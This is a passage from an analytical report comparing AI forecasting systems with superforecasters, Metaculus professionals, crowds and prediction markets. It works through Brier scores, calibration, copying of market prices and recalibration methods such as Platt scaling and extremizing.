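Another objection is that, with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass the superforecasters by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys who expected this. It can easily happen. The intervals above imply a standard error of about 0.009 for a top system's market score. If ten equally accurate systems had independent errors of that size, the luckiest would on average look about 0.014 better than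 it was, nearly three times Cassi's lead. The real entries share many questions, so their errors are not independent and the effect is smaller.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below. The institute waits 50 days before it puts a system on the main leaderboard, which removes some flukes of this kind. Luck is also a weaker explanation now that systems from several companies have reached similar scores. But all of these systems are compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky with their questions in 2024, every AI system looks better. The 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July therefore don't independently confirm that AI systems forecast better.

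Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions reward looking up data. The templates and sources for dataset questions are now public, so developers can tune their systems to questions that the superforecasters were seeing for the first time. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is one reason it considers the market result significant. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much like the dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The objection narrows what the scores show but doesn't dispute them. Scoring the data-heavy market questions separately from those about one-off political events would show how much the objection matters.

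Good Judgment's counterexample is a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, while Good Judgment claims that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%. Rates were cut, so the superforecasters got a perfect score for that forecast. But the Federal Reserve schedules only eight rate decisions a year, which is too few to test calibration.

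### Metaculus's professionals against teams of bots

Metaculus's comparison avoids ForecastBench's main weakness, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. For a yes/no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for the actual outcome).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 70% and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. If it doesn't happen, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.3) = +28.8. When the true chance is 70%, the expected score is −2.2, so a ten-percentage-point error by the bots on every such question lowers their average score by only about two points.

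A confident mistake lowers the score far more. If the bots give 1% to an event that happens and the Pros give it 50%, the bots lose 391 points. Over 93 questions, that mistake lowers their average by 4.2 points.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's score in every season with a comparison.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant Pro win |
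|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots nearly caught up with the Pros in spring 2026. That season, 173 bots entered, and ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. The 95% interval for the score ran from −4.87 to +2.37. The bots gained almost 19 points on the previous result, about four times the standard error of the difference. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gain, though the spring questions may have suited the bots better.

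Metaculus chose the team from the bots that did best on questions the Pros hadn't answered, then compared it with the Pros on 99 other questions. A bot that did well on the first set by luck would not be expected to be lucky again on the second. When many bots enter, some will score well by chance, and this design reduces that problem much better than a leaderboard does. Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

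On the 63 yes/no questions alone, the bots' spring score was slightly worse, at −2.51, so the Pros were still a little ahead on the type of question that most of this report's evidence concerns. The bots scored −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 numeric ones, where the score compares how much probability each team put close to the true value. All three groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

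In the summer season the gap was almost zero, with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.6 to +6.0, wider than in spring. The two seasons together show that the bots caught up a lot, but the Pros may still be ahead.

Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

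Ordinary models did worse than the specialised bots. In spring, Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, and none reached the top ten. Each ran one model with the same prompt, and most or all used a news service. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that models tested with a standard prompt would pass the Pros by mid-2027. Someone who just asks a chatbot for a probability is unlikely to get a forecast as accurate as the bot team's.

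### The Metaculus Cup and an earlier comparison

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

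The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because anyone can enter and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. It rewards forecasters for being closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can answer every question early and update all day. It also covers only about four months. Still, de Neufville (2026) recalls in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he argued the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now considers them close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

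Some human forecasters now use AI themselves. Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, who consults the company's AI as he would a fellow professional when making his own predictions. Unless the institute bans such help, its new superforecaster round will partly measure how well people forecast with AI.

An earlier paper by Janna Lu, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concludes that a group of Metaculus experts were far ahead of OpenAI's o3, but the Brier scores it gives for them are different statistics. The score of 0.135 for o3 is an average over 334 questions, while the experts' 0.0225 is a median over 157 questions.

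Median squared error can make any confident forecaster look excellent. Someone who gives 85% to events that happen 85% of the time has a squared error of 0.0225 when the event happens and 0.7225 when it doesn't, so their median is 0.0225 but their average is 0.1275.

Lu also reports an average of 0.157 for the experts, which is worse than o3's by 0.022, or only about one standard error. On a second set of questions, the experts averaged 0.122 over 41 questions and o3 averaged 0.138 over 130. Neither set shows a clear winner, and in both the experts answered only some of the models' questions. Lu tested the models after the events had resolved, so even a tie would be weaker evidence than a tie in a live tournament.

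### What equal accuracy says about calibration

Two forecasters can be equally accurate but differ greatly in calibration. Suppose people and an AI system answer questions with a base rate of 40%, so the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition is 0.24.

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Brier score | Brier score after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
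| People | 0.002 | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| AI system | 0.022 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.078 |

The AI system and the people have the same Brier score, but the AI's typical calibration error is about 15 percentage points and the people's is about 4. The AI is better at telling which events will happen, so it would be well ahead after recalibration. The Brier scores would also be equal if the two rows were swapped, but then the people would be well ahead after recalibration.

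The published ForecastBench scores alone are very weak evidence about the superforecasters' calibration. The reliability term can't be larger than the Brier score, so the superforecasters' 0.083 on market questions shows only that their typical calibration error was at most about 29 percentage points.

In Metaculus's spring results, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, yet the average was close to a tie because many of the bots' wins were larger. This would happen if the Pros gave more extreme probabilities. For example, if the Pros give 95% to a group of events and the bots give 90%, the Pros gain 5.4 points for each event that happens and lose 69.3 for each one that doesn't.

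- If 95% of the events happen, the Pros are calibrated, the bots are hedging, and the Pros win by an average of 1.7 points.
- If 90% happen, the Pros are overconfident, the bots are calibrated, and the bots win by 2.1 points.
- If about 93% happen, the teams tie, with the Pros slightly overconfident and the bots slightly hedging.

In all three cases the Pros win at least 90% of the questions, so counting wins can't show which team is better calibrated. A reliability diagram would, but neither the institute's July post nor Metaculus's spring report includes one, or a Murphy decomposition, for either side. Lu charts calibration for the models but not for the experts, and the chart shows the overconfidence at high probabilities described in the first section. Cassi told the institute that it applies no final correction because current models are already broadly well calibrated, but Bastani and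 colleagues give no chart to support that claim.

The best-known finding about superforecasters in this coverage also concerns discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters did this as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The finding doesn't establish that superforecasters are well calibrated, because a forecaster could discriminate this well and still give probabilities that were consistently too high.

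A calibration chart of ForecastBench's superforecaster forecasts would describe only the group's median, which can be underconfident even when every member is calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each has an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Both are calibrated and their median is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%. Events like this will therefore happen about 84% of the time, and the median will look underconfident. An individual superforecaster's chart might look quite different.

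Anyone could draw the group's chart from the forecasts the institute publishes, but the small number of questions would make it imprecise. With 57 market questions in ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of about 0.13 by chance. The figure would be only slightly lower for the 63 yes/no questions from Metaculus's spring season. It would fall to about 0.04 for the 521 dataset forecasts if they were independent, but most of them repeat the same question with a different date. Combining several Metaculus seasons would measure the Pros' calibration more precisely. It would help less with the bots, because their developers change them between seasons.

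## Models compared with crowds and market prices

Superforecasters have answered few of the questions that researchers put to models, but many of those questions have a crowd median or a market price from the day of the forecast. Researchers have compared models with these medians and prices since 2023. The models in the early tests are long out of date, but we can still learn from how those tests went wrong.

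### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) evaluated GPT-4 as an entrant in a three-month Metaculus tournament. It compared the model's forecasts on yes/no questions with the crowd median at the end of the same day, when a typical question had 37 human forecasters. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for news and combined six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) used the median forecast of twelve models in a later Metaculus tournament.

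| Forecaster | Questions | Model's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 23 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| News-search system | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Median of twelve models | 31 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The near-tie in the last row is weak evidence that the model matches the crowd. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a model lead of about 0.07 to a crowd lead of about 0.09. Schoenegger and colleagues found the two equivalent, but their test counted any difference under 0.081 as equivalent, and that threshold is more than twice the crowd's clear lead of 0.03 over the news-search system.

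Small question sets also explain why GPT-4 trailed the crowd by 0.13 in one tournament but beat it by 0.04 in the next, where GPT-4 scored 0.15.

Schoenegger and Park published no calibration chart, but their figures allow a rough check. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability given in each forecast. GPT-4's forecasts had a mean of about 44% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, which gives an expected score of 0.20, the same as its actual score. The crowd's forecasts had a mean of about 39% and a standard deviation of 29 points, which gives an expected score of 0.155. The crowd's actual score of 0.07 was much better, so it was either hedging or lucky. Schoenegger and Park had suspected GPT-4 of hedging, but found no significant difference in spread between its forecasts and the crowd's.

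Halawi and colleagues describe both their system and the crowd as well calibrated, and their charts support this. On the questions they used for tuning, most of the system's remaining error was hedging, which they suspect safety training caused. The calibration errors they report, 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd, probably measure the typical error of a single forecast, because they would be enormous as calibration errors and are very close to the square roots of the two Brier scores (0.42 and 0.39).

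The twelve models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this lean towards yes with acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. They report that the average was significantly above 50%, but that doesn't show a bias, since events can happen more than half the time. If the 57% average had been right, about 18 events would have happened. The actual count is only 1.5 standard deviations lower, so the lean could be due to chance.

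They also call the models' median forecast overconfident, partly because its reliability term in Murphy's decomposition was 0.041. But with 31 questions spread over six bins, a calibrated forecaster would get about 0.04 by chance alone.

### Why a crowd is hard to beat

Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. Their mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and this holds in general:

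squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

The mean of a crowd's forecasts never scores worse than its members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. The rule isn't exact for medians, but they usually benefit too. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus finding that combining the predictions of all its forecasters consistently beat combining only those of the best 5, 10 or 30.

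The previous section's objection to comparing a single model with a crowd median therefore also applies to GPT-4's tournament result. The twelve models had an average Brier score of 0.23 individually and 0.20 as a group. A fairer test would compare a single model with a typical person, or a group of models with a group of people. Even then, models trained on much the same text probably share more of their errors than people do, so averaging their forecasts helps less.

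Halawi and colleagues looked for conditions in which their system could beat the crowd. On the tuning questions, it did much better than the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246 (lower is better). On new test questions in the same range, its lead almost disappeared, at 0.238 against 0.240.

### How well calibrated crowds and markets are

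Halawi and colleagues plot crowd forecasts that stay close to the diagonal, and they cite earlier work with the same result. As the previous section explained, a median forecast can still be too close to 50% when the forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, which may have happened in the 2023 tournament.

A market price can also be an unreliable probability because few people have traded on it. Trading volume on the Polymarket questions that Wang and colleagues used ranged from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of $10,400. In a market that small, one trader can move the price a long way.

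Prices near 0 or 1 can also stay wrong because traders would earn too little by correcting them. Suppose an event a year away has a 1% chance, but a contract that pays a dollar if it happens costs 4 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can buy the opposite contract for 96 cents and expect 99 cents back, a gain of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making, and the price can stay at four times the true probability. This problem matters less when the event is only days away or the exchange pays interest on traders' stakes. For distant, unlikely events, a model that disagrees with the price may be better calibrated than the market.

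Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 69% of Polymarket users lose money. That suggests most people can't beat the price after costs, but it doesn't show that events priced at 90 cents happen 90% of the time.

Researchers sometimes use "market" loosely. ForecastBench's market questions include some from Metaculus, where people forecast without trading, and some from Manifold, where they trade with play money.

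### When the model can see the price

A model that copies a calibrated market price will look calibrated, because it will have the same reliability diagram and discrimination as the market. These measures therefore don't show whether the model could assess the event by itself.

On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 did little more than copy the market prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. This closeness is better evidence of copying than the correlation, because a model that moved every price halfway towards 50% would correlate perfectly with the market and still be badly calibrated.

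Scoring rules can also reward models for copying the crowd. In a presentation of the original ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues explained that the benchmark scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast. A model that repeated the crowd's forecast would therefore get an excellent provisional score whether or not the crowd was right.

A model that can search the web may find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. In the *Financial Times* test of interest-rate forecasts, the AI system "relied heavily on market-based trackers", according to its own explanation, which Good Judgment quotes. Its tie with the market is therefore weak evidence of independent skill.

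### The Copier Line analysis

In August 2026, the pseudonymous author Dominus posted an analysis of 423,396 resolved market-question forecasts from ForecastBench on a discussion forum. Dominus calculated that a "copier", an imaginary forecaster that submits the price from the prompt unchanged, would score 70.9 on the Brier Index.

ForecastBench's own baseline models scored a median of 51.5 without the market price in the prompt, little better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1. Both runs used the same questions, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the price. But the models still did worse than if they had copied the price, by about 0.017 in squared error. If their changes to the price contained no useful information, a gap of that size implies that they typically moved it by about 13 percentage points.

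Dominus also tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they were given. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The published scoring documents support much of the method. Bastani and colleagues confirm the difficulty adjustment described in the previous section, and that the price in the prompt is typically ten days old. But according to the analysis, the 442 entries lost to the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so even an entry that copied the older price exactly would usually have lost.

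The count would therefore be lower against the price that entries saw, though Dominus doesn't report by how much. A simpler comparison on the public leaderboard, without a significance test, gives some idea of the difference. Of 273 entries, 239 (88%) scored no better than the newer price and 204 (75%) no better than the older one. It is also unclear from the analysis whether the 527 entries include runs that received no price.

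Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) came close to a significant lead over the newer price. Dominus argues that neither result needs correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but much less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it already ranked highly on largely the same questions.

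About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On these questions, a model that departs from the price can gain little and lose a lot. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. The results were similar for the system from Halawi and colleagues on its tuning questions. Hedging alone could produce this pattern, because pulling forecasts towards 50% does the most harm when the price is near 0% or 100% and none when it is 50%.

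### Fifty-four questions without the price

FABench, the backtest by Wang and colleagues, tests whether models can match a market by doing their own research. It has 54 questions with a Polymarket price. The models could search for news, but the search tool blocked 14 prediction-market sites and the prompt prohibited the use of market probabilities. The models may still have seen some market odds quoted in news articles.

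Without search, all eight models scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market on the Brier Index. With search, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. This suggests that much of the market's advantage came from public information that a model can find by searching.

The test is too small to show that any model beats the market, and Wang and colleagues give no interval for the comparison. The likely size of the interval can be estimated from the difference in squared error on one question, which is

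(p − y)² − (m − y)² = (p − m)(p + m − 2y),

where p is the model's forecast, m is the market price and y is the outcome. Suppose p and m typically differ by 20 points, and both score about 58 on the Brier Index, which means a typical error of 0.42. The difference is then typically about 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.17 per question. Over 54 questions its average has a standard error of 0.17/√54 = 0.023, or about 2.7 points on the Brier Index.

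The 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. The best model's lead is only one standard error, and the best of eight models would often get that far ahead by luck. Reliably detecting a true lead of 2.7 points would take about 420 independent questions.

The market may also have been at a slight disadvantage. In 21 of the 54 cases, Wang and colleagues matched a question written for the benchmark with a contract on the same event. In 19 of these pairs, the contract used a different source to settle the outcome or a different rule for postponements, so its price was for a slightly different question. Many of the markets were also small.

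These results don't contradict the Copier Line analysis. ForecastBench's baseline models received a market price but had no search tools. FABench tested newer models that could search but weren't given the price.

### How to test whether a model adds information

A model's forecasts can contain information that the market price lacks, even if they score no better than the price. Suppose 200 events are all priced at 50%. A model gives 100 of them a 70% chance, and 60 happen. It gives the other 100 a 30% chance, and 40 happen. The model and the price both have a Brier score of 0.25, but the events the model rated more likely did happen more often.

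| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Price | 0.25 |
| Model | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 0.24 |

The model is overconfident, and its Brier score is no better than the market's. But its forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, which the price doesn't do here. Averaging the forecasts with the price gives 60% and 40%, which match how often the events happened. A model that copied the price would also tie with the market, but averaging its forecasts with the price would change nothing.

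Ranking models by their lead over the market price doesn't reveal this difference. *Beyond Brier* points out that when every model answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score shifts every model's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

To score a blend, an analyst moves the price part of the way towards the model's forecast, to m + w(p − m). The weight that gives the lowest Brier score is

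w = Σ(p − m)(y − m) / Σ(p − m)².

A weight of 0 means the model adds nothing in this kind of blend. In the example, the best weight is 0.5. The analyst should choose the weight on one set of questions and score the blend on another, because the best weight for a given set will nearly always seem to help on that set.

Halawi and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. The blend had a Brier score of 0.146 on the test questions, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.179 for the system (lower is better). These scores imply that the system and the crowd typically differed by about 24 percentage points, and that the best weight for the system was about 0.23, close to the 0.20 they used. The blend's improvement of 0.003 over the crowd is roughly 2.5 standard errors if the questions are independent, so the system probably added some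 information even though it was clearly less accurate than the crowd.

Schoenegger and Park also reported a combined score of 0.13, but they got it by averaging GPT-4's Brier score with the crowd's. That isn't the score of a combined forecast, so it can't show whether GPT-4 added anything to the crowd's forecast.

The other test is a logistic regression on both forecasts:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the model's forecast.

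If c is clearly above 0, the model's forecast helps predict outcomes once the price is known. If the price is calibrated and already reflects all the information in the model's forecast, a and c should be close to 0 and b close to 1.

Several things can make a model seem to add information when it doesn't, or hide information that it has:

- The model may have newer news than the price. Both should come from the same moment, or the test may only measure the delay.
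- The price itself may be miscalibrated. If a market hedges, a model that copies the price and makes it more extreme will improve on it without knowing anything more about the events. The blend should therefore also beat a recalibrated version of the price.
- The two forecasts may be almost identical. With a correlation of 0.994, like GPT-4.5's, the standard error of c is about nine times as large as it would be for unrelated forecasts, so the same precision takes more than 80 times as many questions.

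The cleanest design is to collect the model's forecast before it sees any price, then blend the two. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts, showed them the crowd median, and asked for an update. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd median did significantly better than the updates, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. They didn't report the crowd's score at that point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the updates or the averages beat the crowd alone.

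## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts

A developer can reduce calibration error by adjusting a model's forecasts after it makes them, averaging several forecasts, or training the model on outcomes. Adjusting forecasts afterwards takes the fewest resources because it requires only a list of past forecasts and their outcomes.

### Recalibration with two numbers

The usual rule comes from the logistic regression that measures calibration slope and intercept:

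corrected log-odds = a + b × raw log-odds

Most papers call this Platt scaling. In the 200-question example from the measurement section, the regression gave a = −0.33 and b = 0.65. A forecast of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so its corrected log-odds are −0.33 + 0.65 × 2.20 = 1.10, which is a probability of 75%.

| Raw forecast | Corrected forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 15% |
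| 40% | 36% | 35% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |

The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.176.

If a is 0, a slope below 1 shrinks every forecast towards 50%, which suits an overconfident model, while a slope above 1 pushes every forecast away from 50%, which suits a model that hedges. Forecasters call the second adjustment extremizing. In the example, a is negative, so the rule pulls forecasts towards 28% instead of 50%. The temperature adjustment from the section on preference tuning is the same rule with a = 0 and b = 1/temperature.

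Isotonic regression finds the corrected values that best fit the outcomes while never giving a higher raw forecast a lower corrected value. It doesn't assume a straight-line relationship in log-odds. In the example, it would return 15%, 35% and 75%, because the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts. If 50% of the events forecast at 60% happened, but only 40% of an equal number forecast at 70% did, it would correct both forecasts to 45%.

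Isotonic regression needs more data because of its flexibility. If a model's three highest forecasts all came true, isotonic regression would raise them to 100%, and the log score would become infinite if a later event given that corrected forecast did not happen.

### How much of the gain carries over to new questions

The drop in Brier score from 0.184 to 0.176 overstates the benefit of the correction, because part of the error it removes is due to chance. Without that part, the example's reliability term was 0.0057. On new questions, the sampling errors in a and b would add roughly 0.0017 to the Brier score, so the expected gain is about 0.004, half the drop on the original questions. If a and b were fitted on only 50 questions, their sampling errors would add about 0.007, and the correction would on average make this model's forecasts worse.

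A developer should therefore fit the rule on one set of questions and score it on another, preferably a later one. Dai and colleagues fitted their corrections on 1,917 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested them on the 1,614 later questions described in the section on stated and token probabilities. Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

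| Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 / 0.146 | 0.034 / 0.129 | 0.038 / 0.129 | 0.027 / 0.125 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 / 0.157 | 0.051 / 0.139 | 0.043 / 0.138 | 0.045 / 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 / 0.158 | 0.079 / 0.142 | 0.040 / 0.137 | 0.046 / 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 / 0.185 | 0.094 / 0.151 | 0.054 / 0.141 | 0.050 / 0.137 |

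All the corrections helped every model, and the best ECE for Claude is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance. The results probably understate how well Platt scaling can work, because Dai and colleagues applied it to the raw probability instead of its log-odds. In that version, no choice of parameters leaves a calibrated forecast unchanged, and it raised the ECE of a model that was already fairly well calibrated from 0.046 to 0.061.

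The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator in the last column is Dai and colleagues' own method, a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) that takes the question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 earlier questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. It couldn't learn the width from outcomes alone, because a narrow and a wide distribution with the same mean get the same score whatever happens.

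The calibrator's Brier scores were the best for all four models, but much of its advantage may come from the questions. When Dai and colleagues gave it the question without another model's forecast, it scored 0.140, better than any of the four models' uncorrected forecasts. It had probably learned which kinds of question usually resolve yes.

Testing a correction on questions it wasn't fitted on can still overstate its benefit if those questions are related to the ones used for fitting. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) corrected each of 400 ForecastBench questions with a rule fitted on the others. The questions came from only two forecast dates, two weeks apart. The share-price questions resolved yes 20% of the time on one date and 45% on the other, so the shares probably moved together. Fitting the rule on other share questions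 from the same date would then leak information about the answer. Fitting it on one date's questions and testing it on the other's would prevent this.

### When the questions or the system change

A correction is fitted to one system's forecasts on one mix of questions. Dai and colleagues fitted correction rules on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

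| Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression made calibration worse for both models, likely because the fitting and test sets had different base rates. If most events in the fitting set don't happen, the fitted rule lowers forecasts, even on a test set where more events do. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes each question as input, which may be why it still helped.

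A rule fitted on one set of questions can still improve forecasts on another. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that averages ten forecasts from agents that search the news. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average had a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling fitted on the older questions that Halawi and colleagues released lowered the score to 0.1104, about half the improvement from a rule fitted on ForecastBench itself, which lowered it to 0.1071.

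If a system answers several kinds of question, one rule may be wrong for all of them. Murphy's system, BLF, adds a separate intercept for each source:

corrected log-odds = a + δ(source) + b × raw log-odds

A penalty keeps each δ small unless the data clearly support a larger one, so the correction for a source with few questions also draws on data from the other sources.

The paper's abstract reports significant gains from this step, but its table doesn't show them for the full system. BLF had a Brier Index of 73.4 without correction and 73.8 with either a single rule or separate intercepts, which is not a significant difference. Separate intercepts helped much more when the same model had only a plain prompt with a typical base rate or market price, and no search tools. The single rule changed almost nothing in that setup, while separate intercepts raised the score from 65.3 to 68.0. Related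 questions from the same two dates may have inflated this gain.

Choosing among forecasts also changes their calibration, even if the model stays the same. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that rates how likely an answer is to be right. Answers it rated at 80–90% were right 92% of the time. When the model picked the highest-rated of 32 candidate answers, picks with that same rating were right only 78% of the time, because a high rating is more likely to be an overestimate when it is the highest of many. Someone who acts only on the forecasts that differ most from a market price would have the same problem, and should fit the correction on forecasts selected in the same way.

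### Averaging several runs

Averaging repeated runs of one model lowers the squared error by the variance of the forecasts, just as averaging a crowd's forecasts does. In *AIA Forecaster*, a single run scored 0.1182 on the ForecastBench questions and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. The difference implies that runs on the same question typically varied by about 6 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

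BLF gained 1.2 points on the Brier Index by averaging five runs instead of using one. It averages log-odds rather than probabilities, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. For example, averaging forecasts of 1% and 10% gives 5.5% with probabilities and 3.2% with log-odds. Using log-odds instead of probabilities made no significant difference to BLF's score. A developer who averages log-odds has to cap forecasts of 0% and 100%, because a single one would determine the average.

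Averaging forecasts from several runs gives no extra weight to a run that found the decisive fact. For example, BLF forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would label the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One of its five runs found that the site uses fixed map images that are slow to change, and its final probability was 28%. The average was 57%, and the label didn't change.

*AIA Forecaster* tries to recover such facts with a supervisor, a model that looks for disagreements among the ten runs, searches for evidence to settle them, and changes the average only when it is highly confident. This scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the plain mean. That small gain is less than the difference between the two scores the paper gives for a single run, 0.1182 in one table and 0.1199 in another. Supervisors that couldn't search did worse than the plain mean, scoring 0.1168 when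 they wrote a new forecast and 0.1191 when they picked one of the ten. Murphy briefly tried a similar supervisor that could search, and it also did worse than the mean.

Combining forecasts from different models helps only if the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. When Murphy added forecasts from two weaker models, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ForecastBench score fell with each addition. All three models had the same prompts, tools and search results, so their forecasts were too similar for combining them to make up for the difference in quality.

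A model's forecast can be combined with a market price, which is a more independent source. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market had 0.111. A blend with one-third of the weight on the model did better than either, scoring 0.106. The questions came from 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 separate markets would be.

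### When to extremize an average

In the section on superforecasters, two forecasters at 70% had separate pieces of evidence that together justified 84%. Someone with both pieces should add up the two forecasters' log-odds, but averaging divides that sum by the number of forecasters. Doubling the average log-odds of 0.85 restores the 84%. If all the forecasters have the same evidence, the right multiplier is 1. Real groups fall somewhere between these cases:

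log-odds of the combined forecast = d × average log-odds of the forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* shows that multiplying the averaged log-odds by d to extremize them is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = d. It takes d = √3 (about 1.73) from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden and applies it to the mean probability, so a forecast of 60% becomes 67%. This lowered the Brier score of the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The paper reports the same score for the complete system, which includes the supervisor, so the supervisor may add nothing once the forecasts are extremized.

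Ten runs of one model share their training and much of their evidence, so d should be close to 1 if each run is calibrated. The larger value probably also corrects for hedging in the individual runs. The paper's example is a model that writes 60% when the true chance is about 85%, and it suggests that preference tuning may be the cause.

The superforecasters' median on the same questions would have scored best with a multiplier of 1.72. This is direct evidence that their median was too cautious, as expected of people who worked mostly alone.

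Developers can't assume that a multiplier of √3 will suit their own model and questions. BLF also multiplies its average log-odds, but by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as its runs disagree more. Tuning set this factor to 1 on ForecastBench but below 1 on 113 Metaculus questions, where the average needed to move toward 50%. For the overconfident model in the 200-question example, multiplying by √3 would turn 90% into 98% and 10% into 2%, and worsen the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.198.

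### Rewards that favour the true probability

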